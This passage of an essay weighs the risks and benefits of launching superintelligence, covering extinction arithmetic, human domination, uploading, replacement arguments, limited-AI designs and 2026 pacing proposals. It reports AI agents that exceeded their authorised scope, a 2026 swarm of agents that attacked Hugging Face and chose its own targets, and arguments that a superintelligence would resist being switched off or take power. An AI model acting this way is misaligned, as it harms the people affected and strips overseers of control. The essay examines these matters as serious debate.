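Finally, the sum treats death as the worst that can happen. Several commenters feared a future in which a few people, or the machines, rule everyone else forever and treat them cruelly. The medicine that could keep a free person healthy for 1,400 years could keep a prisoner alive just as long. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 20 per cent, and that a year in such a future is ten times as bad as a good year is good. A 7 per cent chance of that future would then be enough to cancel the whole expected gain. Nobody knows how likely it is, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. (A milder loss, in which people live well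 but no longer run their own affairs, doesn't appear in the sum either.)

### When future people count

On the impersonal view, extinction would also prevent all the lives that could have come later. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known argument from this. Stars will shine for billions of years, and civilisation could in principle spread to many of them. A delay of a few decades would lose very little of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. Bostrom therefore concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

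In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The estimate assumes that about 10^16 people could still be born. Häggström once wrote that he would be very uneasy if politicians took it literally, and he feels the same about the new paper, which reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Both papers multiply a probability by an enormous benefit, which was the lives of future people in 2013 and is extra centuries of life for people now alive in 2026.

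*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies *Astronomical Waste* as the main reason some people judge AI by different standards from housing, medicine or even war. The essay rejects this special treatment. One reason to be wary of it is that we can hardly tell what a delay now would change in a million years. But we don't need to predict that far ahead to know that extinction would leave humanity with no future.

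The impersonal view doesn't favour waiting forever, because humanity faces other dangers that superintelligence might help with. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) examines this trade-off. Suppose that these other dangers have a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity each year, that superintelligence would remove them, and that safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year. Waiting then helps until the AI risk is down to about 1 per cent, when another year of research would cut it by a tenth of a percentage point, the same as the risk from the other dangers during that year. Starting from an AI risk of 50 per cent, that takes about 37 years. For people now alive, the best delay was 9.4 years, with superintelligence launched when the AI risk was 19 per cent.

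Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner, so would not always make humanity safer.

The economist Charles Jones considers wealth rather than the far future in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, according to Bostrom's summary, a planner chooses how long to run an AI to maximize total welfare, when the AI speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction in any year. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more.

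Suppose that AI is the only source of growth, and that it raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose also that people value a year of life at six times their present annual consumption. Another year of AI then adds 10 per cent of a year's consumption to every later year. The 1 per cent risk of losing those years is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption from each, so people should continue. As they get richer, an extra car or holiday matters less to them, but being alive matters as much as ever. The value of a year of life therefore rises relative to consumption, and they should stop when it reaches ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

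If each doubling of consumption brings the same increase in welfare, they should stop after forty years. By then they would be 55 times as rich, but would have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If the value of an extra pound falls with the square of consumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a risk of about 4 per cent. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, and the acceptable risk is seven or eight times as high under the first as under the second.

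The planner in Jones's model accepts a much greater total risk of extinction if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of healthy life don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods do. The prospect of great wealth is therefore a poor reason to risk extinction, at least for people who are already comfortable, and the case for taking the risk depends mostly on medicine.

### How large the risk might be

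Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose or inspect the goals that result, and that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. They also argue that humanity would get no second try. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing centres needed for it, and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, but Bostrom reports that they would first breed a team of genetically engineered geniuses to make it safe.

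Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but doubts this kind of reasoning. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out wrong. Häggström replies that Amodei should explain any grounds for optimism his experience gives him. The AI agents that exceeded their authorised scope in 2026 are some evidence for the pessimists, since their developers clearly didn't have full control of them. But breaking rules during a test falls far short of having both the goal of replacing us and the ability to do it.

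Surveys give much lower figures. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median chance they gave of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with a good record. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks talk of an existential threat is nonsense.

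Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. They also don't measure the chance of catastrophe if somebody launched a superintelligence today, which Bostrom's model requires. A researcher who answers 5 per cent may expect decades of safety research first, or may doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence at all, and could still think that a launch today would probably kill everyone.

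For the interests of people now alive, these disagreements affect the best launch date less than one might expect. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately at a starting risk of 5 per cent and to wait 15.5 years at 95 per cent. On the impersonal view, with a launch once the risk has fallen to 1 per cent, the delays are about 15 and 43 years. Somebody who shares LeCun's opinion would launch immediately on either view. The rate at which the risk falls matters at least as much as the starting risk, and there are no good estimates of that rate.

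### How soon the cures would come

In the calculation, people stop ageing as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom doesn't expect this of AI just short of AGI, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of patients. A superintelligence would face some of the same delays, because even if it could design a drug in an afternoon, people would still have to take the drug and somebody would have to observe its effects.

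A new drug usually takes more than ten years to develop, much of it spent on human trials, which most drugs fail. Better-designed drugs would presumably fail less often. Some benefits would also show up quickly. About 2 per cent of seventy-year-olds die each year. If a treatment halved that rate, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would record about 300 deaths in three years among those who took it and 600 among the others. But a three-year trial can't show whether the treatment causes cancer after thirty years, or whether anybody will live to 1,400. A superintelligence might predict such effects from an accurate model of the body, but regulators would have to decide whether to believe it. Even Amodei, who is optimistic about medicine, speaks of fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade.

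Suppose that the cure arrives twenty years after the launch and that people die at the usual rate until then. Average life expectancy after a successful launch falls from 1,400 years to about 865, but the limit on x falls only from 97 to 95 per cent. So if all years count equally, slow trials barely affect the argument. But if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the limit falls from 44 to 21 per cent. And if ageing is so complicated that even a superintelligence can add only twenty years to our lives, the limit returns to 33 per cent before any discounting.

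Slow trials of new treatments matter most to people with little time left, who have the strongest reason to want superintelligence soon. An eighty-year-old woman with a life expectancy of ten years has about a 14 per cent chance of living another twenty, so a cure that comes twenty years after the launch of superintelligence would probably be too late for her. One reader suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, she could wait as long as necessary without putting anyone else at risk. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, or in ordinary medicine against ageing, would be a reason to take longer over superintelligence. He thinks there is some chance that present freezing methods are good enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

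## Whether it would be bad for humans to be sidelined or replaced

Even a cure that reached everyone would not settle who runs the world afterwards. Imagine a town where machines do all the work and, as a result, nobody is poor or ill. The machines also make the discoveries, manage the companies and write the laws. People have plenty of time, money and friends, but nothing important depends on what they do or decide.

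The people in this town no longer govern themselves, they may have little left to achieve, and they depend on machines whose goals could change. These losses can occur separately. People who still set the goals and could switch the machines off would govern themselves even if they had no work to do. If the machines' goals could never change, people would be safe but still not in charge.

### The pets of a kind owner

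In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, we would survive only as long as they allowed it, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that becoming pets would be a disaster however kind our owners were.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to respect the interests of those affected, as they themselves see them. An agent can therefore dominate people without ever interfering. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at any time may think twice before complaining about the heating, even if he has been friendly for twenty years. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye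 without fear or flattery, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could do this with a superintelligence.

Democratic governments interfere in people's lives too, but citizens can challenge their decisions and ultimately overthrow them. Sparrow argues that even a machine that asked people what they wanted and then did it would meet the same standard only if people could also overthrow it, and that most writers on superintelligence assume they couldn't.

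Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the same argument would give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. God could interfere in anything we do, and we could never remove him, yet many people who value freedom would be glad of a perfectly good God. Luck concludes that we should want a lot of freedom, but not so much that nobody could stop us from doing something terrible. In his example, a decadent humanity decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten its life of luxury. A machine that could stop us would be better than one that could never act against our interests.

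The example shows that freedom isn't the only thing that matters, but not that the power to stop us should belong to something we can never remove. A court can stop a government from committing a crime, and citizens can still reform the court. Luck also compares the machine to parents, who must have some power over their children that the children can't control. But that power ends as children grow up, while the machine's power over us might never end. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

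He is more persuasive about distant aliens. If a benevolent civilisation could conquer us but never would, we would be unfree by Pettit's definition without knowing it, and it seems odd to wish that such a civilisation didn't exist. Perhaps domination does most of its harm when people know about it and start trying to please whoever has power over them, and people living under a superintelligence would certainly know about it.

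Under a superintelligence, voters would lose their collective power to dismiss a government. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that most of humanity has no influence over nuclear weapons or even over its own governments, which could suggest that most people have little to lose. His claim is true of individuals, since one voter almost never decides an election, but not of voters acting together.

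### Something left to do

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can. People would lose their jobs, and many hobbies would become pointless too. Somebody who goes to the gym to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and somebody who studies to gain knowledge could have it put straight into her brain.

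Bostrom answers that people would still have pleasure, rich experiences, and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, such as running a marathon, which a runner can't achieve by taking a taxi to the finish line. People still play chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Some other purposes would remain because only a particular person can fulfil them, as when a son wants to speak at his father's funeral.

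This answer works well for chess and funerals but less well for medicine. A researcher who spends ten years looking for a cure wants patients to get better. If a machine finds the cure in an afternoon, she can still do the research as a puzzle, but her work no longer helps anyone. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) offers Bostrom's critics some support, since it concedes that overcoming obstacles we set ourselves may add less to a life than overcoming obstacles imposed by the world.

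The philosopher Anna Sarosiek goes further, arguing in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), a review of Kurzweil's latest book, that things matter to us because we are fragile and can lose them. She thinks an immortal could process information forever but could no longer see the world as something that matters. Her argument would count against Bostrom's utopia as well as Kurzweil's.

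Shiller has a good reply to arguments of this kind. We don't teach our children to manage money badly so that they will value financial security more when they get it. Even if a good life needs some hardship, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it needed exactly as much cancer and dementia as we now have. And people in Bostrom's world could still lose things. They could quarrel with a friend or love somebody who didn't love them back.

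People who like being needed would lose something in a world without difficult work. A nurse may find her job exhausting and still be glad that the ward can't manage without her. This loss would be easier to bear than poverty or illness, and many people already live well without important jobs. If people were still in charge, they could also avoid some of the loss by keeping some work for themselves.

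### If the machines change their minds

In Sparrow's account, people who know that the machines might stop treating them well will find it hard to make plans, and will work to please the machines as dogs and cats work to please us. The machines could harm us without driving us extinct, for example if they decided that we use too much land or electricity, or stopped making our medicines.

Even a small yearly chance that the machines will withdraw their support adds up over time. If it were one in a thousand, the chance that they would do so within eighty years would be about 8 per cent. Within the 1,400 years that Bostrom hopes superintelligence could let people live, it would be about 75 per cent, so people with longer lives would need the machines to be more reliable.

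One reply is that the yearly chance would probably fall. Machines that had looked after us for three centuries would have shown something about their character, and human rulers change their minds too. But each new generation of machines might be far more intelligent than the last, so a long record of kindness by earlier machines would be limited evidence about later ones.

Chalmers thinks the answer depends partly on a disagreement between Hume and Kant. If Hume is right, intelligence and goals are independent, so machines could become much more intelligent without their goals changing. If Kant is right, reason requires certain values, so a more intelligent machine might reject its makers' values as irrational and might also be more moral than they were. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

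Developers might try to build machines that could never want to change their values. This would make people safer only if the developers chose the right values. Sparrow points out that a machine with a fixed idea of our interests could keep acting on that idea after we had changed our minds.

### Four places for humans

Chalmers sees four possible places for us in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means having little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because they or we live in a virtual world. He compares it to a country that closes its borders and ignores progress elsewhere. Isolation would let us keep making our own discoveries and laws, but only as long as the machines left us alone.

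Inferiority means sharing a world with machines that surpass us. Chalmers doubts this would work, because the machines would be so much faster. If a machine thought a thousand times as fast as a person, an hour-long meeting would feel like six weeks to it. He also thinks inferiority would make our lives much less significant, even if the machines cared about our happiness above everything else.

He therefore prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. They might start by improving their brains, but to keep up with the machines they would probably have to replace their brains entirely, either bit by bit or by scanning them and running the result on a computer, which is called uploading. As the machines' equals, they could take part in science and politics again and wouldn't have to rely on anyone's kindness.

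Kurzweil's merger of people and machines is a version of integration. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and keeps his earlier date for the singularity, when he expects human brains to be connected to computers in the cloud. Sarosiek objects that Kurzweil treats the political problems as technical ones. The rich would probably get the best enhancements first, so intelligence could become something people buy. A company or government with access to people's thoughts could also monitor or even change them.

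Uploading could therefore bring back the problem it was supposed to solve, since integration makes people the equals of machines only if they also control the hardware they run on. Somebody has to own and power that hardware. If the owner could pause an uploaded person or edit her memories, he would have more power over her than a landlord has over a tenant.

### Whether the copy would be you

In a passage Sarosiek quotes, Kurzweil compares a mind to a JPEG, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a flash drive. But copying a picture creates a second file, which still exists if somebody deletes the first. That is usually all we want from a picture, but people want more from their own survival than for a copy to exist.

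Chalmers imagines a perfect twin with the same memories and the same kind of experiences as you. If somebody kills you and spares the twin, you are dead. Similarly, if a scanner copies a man called Dave without harming him, it seems natural to say that Dave is still the man with the body and the upload is somebody else. It is hard to see why the upload would be Dave just because the scanner destroyed his brain while copying it.

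An equally good argument supports the other side. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After a hundred months he has no biological brain left. It would be strange if he had died in any particular month, since each operation changed so little and he behaved normally throughout. If he can survive this over eight years, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, and perhaps in an instant.

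Chalmers uses the same procedure to argue that uploads would be conscious. If Dave's consciousness vanished suddenly, a single tiny replacement would have to switch it off. If it faded, he would at some stage have only faint or partial experiences while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he thinks consciousness would remain. Some philosophers disagree because they think only living things can be conscious, and Sarosiek holds that a mind without a body would compute but not experience anything.

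In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed her body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31 per cent that she would die. Chalmers would hesitate before an instant upload but would accept a gradual one. That is sensible, but it poses a practical problem for integration, because scanning a dead, frozen brain slice by slice may be possible long before anyone can replace living neurons one at a time. The first uploads might therefore be the most likely to kill the person being uploaded.

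Even gradual uploading might preserve less than people hope. Someone who keeps improving himself for two centuries may end up with almost none of his original memories, tastes or ways of thinking. Whether his existence is a good thing will then matter much more than whether we call him an enhanced human or a machine descended from one.

### Machines as descendants

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would look after us for a while and then go their own way. Sutton made a similar case in the interview with Patel, arguing that succession is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time.

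Patel accepted all four steps, but the last is doubtful. The smartest people don't usually run countries, and a superintelligence might not either if people controlled its chips. Sutton can answer that the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. Even if all four steps are correct, they describe what will happen and don't show that we should welcome it.

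Sutton asks us to take the point of view of the universe. In his history, dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed intelligent beings. Designers could understand and change what they make, whereas we can make children without understanding how their minds work. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) says we should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring or as strangers.

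Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. People in tsarist Russia had good reasons to want change, but would also have been wise to ask what kind was coming.

The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement for faster technological progress, appeal to physics instead. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022) begins with the origin of life, when "matter reconfigures itself such as to extract energy and utility from its environment". In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), one founder, known as Beff, calls his outlook "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist". He says the group came together partly by mocking AI safety and people who "seek to control our lives", whom he sees as holding back civilisation.

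A critic in the forum thread *what are some good critiques of e acc* objects that something isn't good just because the universe does it. Gravity pulls buildings down, but nobody concludes that we should demolish them. According to the critic, e/acc supporters then answer that it is pointless to fight the universe. That is a different claim, and it is rather pessimistic for a movement that celebrates human ambition.

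In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that our lives could mean more if beings like us carried on after our deaths, and that artificial beings could do this. This is a reason to create machine descendants if humanity is going to die out anyway, but a much weaker reason to let humanity die out, because human children can carry on after us too.

### The case for stepping aside

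Shiller gives a more careful argument for replacement. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for future generations, even if the people born into that future would not otherwise have existed. Shiller thinks that if we have a duty not to make the future much worse, we also have a strong reason to make it much better when that requires little sacrifice from us. Artificial beings could be healthier, kinder and happier than people, and might need fewer resources. Once we can create such beings, he argues, the decent thing is to let humanity die out and leave the planet to them.

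He doesn't want anyone to be killed or forced to remain childless. Each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. If diversity matters, he would keep a few small human communities.

The argument works only if the successors are conscious, because a planet of machines that felt nothing would contain no happiness. The successors must also have good lives, and those lives must be worth as much as equally good human lives.

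We can't yet be confident that the machines replacing us would be conscious. Chalmers's argument about Dave applies to machines that copy a brain's workings part by part, but not to an AI system that behaves just as intelligently with a completely different design. Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible, and admits that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever recognise one. If humanity let machines replace it and they turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

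Conscious machines might also be miserable. Shiller assumes that designers could leave out cruelty and despair fairly easily, but present developers can't reliably choose what their systems want. Even successors that started out happy might not stay that way. If they competed for resources, those that copied themselves fastest might take over whether or not they enjoyed their lives, much as evolution favoured our ancestors' survival over their happiness.

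Even if all three conditions are met, it isn't clear why humans would have to disappear. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could live in space would gain almost nothing by taking the Earth as well. Shiller's argument for replacing people then becomes, at most, an argument for creating happy machines somewhere else. It would apply to the Earth only while the machines had to share it with us. During that time, the argument could be dangerous, because very moral machines that accepted it might stop supporting us.

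### Taking humanity's side

The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that people must justify their existence in this way. In his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined superior visitors from space and thought the only question left to ask might be "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes this, along with his warning that hopes of improving ourselves can come close to self-hatred.

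Some philosophers consider a preference for humans a prejudice like racism. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* summarizes Williams's reply that this view is itself an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe. The same reply works against Sutton. The universe has no point of view, so only people and other thinking beings can care whether it would be better off without us.

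*A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, lists several objections by Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer, including that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams underestimates how much favouring our own species resembles racism. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, asks whether partiality always needs a justification, since a racist could also ask which side we are on.

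But racism harms people who exist, whereas deciding not to build our successors harms nobody, because machines we never build can't miss out on anything. On the person-affecting view, Shiller has therefore given us no reason to create them. Williams's loyalty looks quite defensible as a reason to keep humanity going. It would be a poor excuse for mistreating conscious machines once they existed, and Williams didn't use it to excuse cruelty to animals.

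Shiller rules out force, and Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary. But a voluntary replacement would need nearly everyone to agree, and any descendants to keep agreeing for centuries. If 99 per cent of people chose to have no human children, but the remaining 1 per cent kept having them and grew in number by 1 per cent a year, there would be eight billion people again after about 460 years. So if humanity did disappear, it would more likely be because some people had lost the means to refuse.

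### Whether giving machines our values would enslave them

If machines can be persons, people could also wrong them. The philosopher Alva Noë raised this worry in a 2015 essay, NHPR's *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'*, after hearing Bostrom say on the radio that superintelligent machines must have our values. Noë thought the singularity was science fiction, but its ethics shocked him. He argued that unless machines can have values, we are only talking about safe appliances, and that if they can, they are persons like us and imposing our values on them is a form of slavery.

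There may be more than these two possibilities, since a dog wants things without being a person. But even if the machines are persons, they can't choose their first values, any more than children can. A developer who refuses to choose those values leaves them to the training data or to chance, which doesn't make the machine any freer. Patel suggests treating AI as good parents treat their children. Such parents don't plan for their son to become president, but they teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

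The comparison with parents fails if developers make it impossible for an AI to disagree with them. Parents who could design a child to enjoy obeying them forever would be doing something much worse than teaching the child honesty. Sutton has also warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Kevin Kelly argues in *The Technium* that treating AI systems as slaves would be bad for us even if they didn't mind, because we would get used to being masters.

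So Noë is wrong about teaching machines values but has a point about locking those values in. This creates a problem for anyone who also accepts Sparrow's view that people would stay free only if a superintelligence couldn't act against their interests. Sparrow sees a "profound tension" between the freedom of such a machine and our own, and would rather reconsider AI research than sacrifice either. Developers could avoid the conflict by building very capable machines that aren't conscious, but nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

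## Whether the benefits need a singularity, and what people say they want

People could avoid being ruled or replaced by superintelligent machines by not building them, but they would give up any good that only such machines could bring. In the 2014 essay for the IEET, Hay thought they would lose little, because "humans do not need the singularity to live much better lives". Hay wanted separate, specialised computers under human control. One would translate languages, another would help doctors diagnose diseases, and robots would tend vertical farms. Hay hoped that within a few decades everyone could have very cheap solar energy and 3-D printed goods, and that biotechnology would end diseases and stop or reverse ageing.

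### What the extra speed would buy

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports Hay's argument. It does one job and has saved biologists an enormous amount of laboratory work. But to develop a medicine, people still have to choose a target, find a drug that fits it and run the trials.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI that can speed up research in general could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect much longer healthy lives and great abundance if this goes well. They also expect new weapons, new ways to seize power, and a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse. Slower progress might lead to the same medicines and leave more time for these decisions, but many people would die before the medicines arrived.

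Bostrom's simple calculation on delay and deaths compares superintelligence with medicine as it is now. If specialised tools could instead find the same cure for ageing in fifty years, with no risk of extinction, the average person could expect about 430 more years of life. The highest risk at which launching superintelligence immediately is better would then fall from 97 to 69 per cent. If the tools took only twenty years, that limit would fall to 38 per cent, but if they added just twenty years to the average life, it would still be 96 per cent. So Hay's alternative can be much slower than superintelligence and still weaken the case for an immediate launch, as long as it eventually defeats ageing, though nobody knows whether specialised tools can do that.

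### Three plans for limited AI

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out a similar idea, which he calls comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a design. People planning a hospital might have one service draw floor plans and another estimate their costs, then choose among the results. Developing AI also consists of tasks, so services could do that too. Eventually, services could do almost anything people wanted done, without any single system having plans of its own.

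Drexler's report is mainly a forecast and doesn't propose a ban. He argues that once the services exist, a general agent (an AI system that pursues goals by acting on its own) would add little, so people would have little reason to build a dangerous one. This would address Sparrow's worry about having a master. But if services automate AI research, the software loop can run just as it would with agents, and progress could still become too fast for people to follow or steer. Drexler's world could therefore go through a singularity without anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine.

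In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre does call for a ban on building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would still allow tools like AlphaFold, which is highly capable but narrow and doesn't act by itself, and self-driving cars, which act by themselves but can only drive.

These qualities are hard to measure, so he would enforce the ban mainly by limiting computing power. Nobody could use more than 10^27 calculations to train a system, or more than 10^20 a second to run one. A data centre running at 10^20 calculations a second would reach the training limit in about four months. He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems liable for any harm, even if they had been careful.

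Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure autonomy. But a fixed limit on calculations gets weaker as software improves. If software efficiency triples every year, a training run at the limit will achieve as much after three years as a run with 27 times as many calculations would today. Regulators would have to cut the limit by two thirds each year to keep the same systems out of reach.

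Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, would limit an AI's agency instead of its intelligence. He and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part forms theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain the world, not to please people or achieve goals in it. If a chemist asked whether a compound would damage the liver, it might answer that the chance was 12 per cent, but it wouldn't order the compound and start a trial. It could also check other AI agents by estimating how likely each proposed action was to cause serious harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

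Bengio's Scientist AI could easily become part of an agent. Somebody could ask it which action was most likely to make money, have a simple program carry out that action, and then ask again. The two programs together would be an agent, although neither is one by itself. The design would therefore need rules about who may use it and what they may connect it to.

### Whether limited systems would stay limited

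Companies might abandon these limits because agents are more useful. If a job has ten steps that each take a computer one minute, an agent working alone finishes in ten minutes. If a person spends an hour checking each step, the job takes just over ten hours. An agent can also choose its own experiments, which may help it learn faster than a system that waits for questions. By 2026 all the leading companies were building general agents, though Drexler had thought people would have little use for them.

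This is strong evidence about what companies do when the law lets them, but weaker evidence about what they would do under a rule that bound everyone. Airlines could save money by flying with one pilot, but regulators require two, so they don't compete this way.

Tools might also become dangerous when people connect them. Hay asked how anyone could keep a supercomputer away from other machines once every device was on the same network. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) quotes a member of an expert panel who said that if 100 or 200 agents were linked across several continents, "no one would know what was going on". Two hundred systems can form 19,900 pairs, so inspectors could hardly test every combination.

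SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. The case shows that a company can fail to contain its AI systems even when it is trying to. Hay's claim that it would be "easy" to stop AI from passing a certain level of risk now looks like the weakest part of the essay. These were general agents, however, so the case doesn't show that a translator and a diagnosis program would do the same.

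### Slowing down without stopping

In 2026, some AI companies and their employees took a position between Hay's refusal and a race. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in June that the world would be better off with the ability to slow or temporarily stop AI development. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

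On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as the blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers "don't want a pause". Some wanted more than the letter requested, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*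 (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets that nobody had given them. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he argues that even one or two extra years now could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well.

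His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They might need government help because some forms of coordination could be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step only, and OpenAI promised to match it.

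Unlike Hay, Amodei still wants very powerful AI, only somewhat later. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. A two-year delay would presumably cause similar deaths in other families, but he thinks the extra safety is worth it. He would also slow down earlier than Bostrom, before models reach the critical level, whereas Bostrom would often hurry to AGI and pause before releasing it.

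Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". They have a point, since a common speed limit tends to keep the leaders in front. That is a good reason for a government to set the limit, but not a reason to have no limit.

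The investor David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, argued that companies that don't want superintelligence can agree not to build it, and shouldn't demand their preferred regulations first. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half and thinks pacing is inadequate. But he partly agrees with Sacks. According to SMARTmania, he thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem, because each could stop by itself. If the leading company stopped, the danger might fall a little or a lot, depending on how close its rivals were and whether they followed.

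Neither of the two most important governments has welcomed the plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. A lot of money is also at stake, with about 40 per cent of the American stock market tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios.

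Even governments that wanted to set a pace would need something to measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* prefers a limit on risk itself, which independent assessors would check. Its example is a rule that companies must keep existential risk below 1 per cent a month. A company just inside that limit every month would still run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year and 21 per cent over two. The assessors would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and they might easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

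### What the public says

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It has at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

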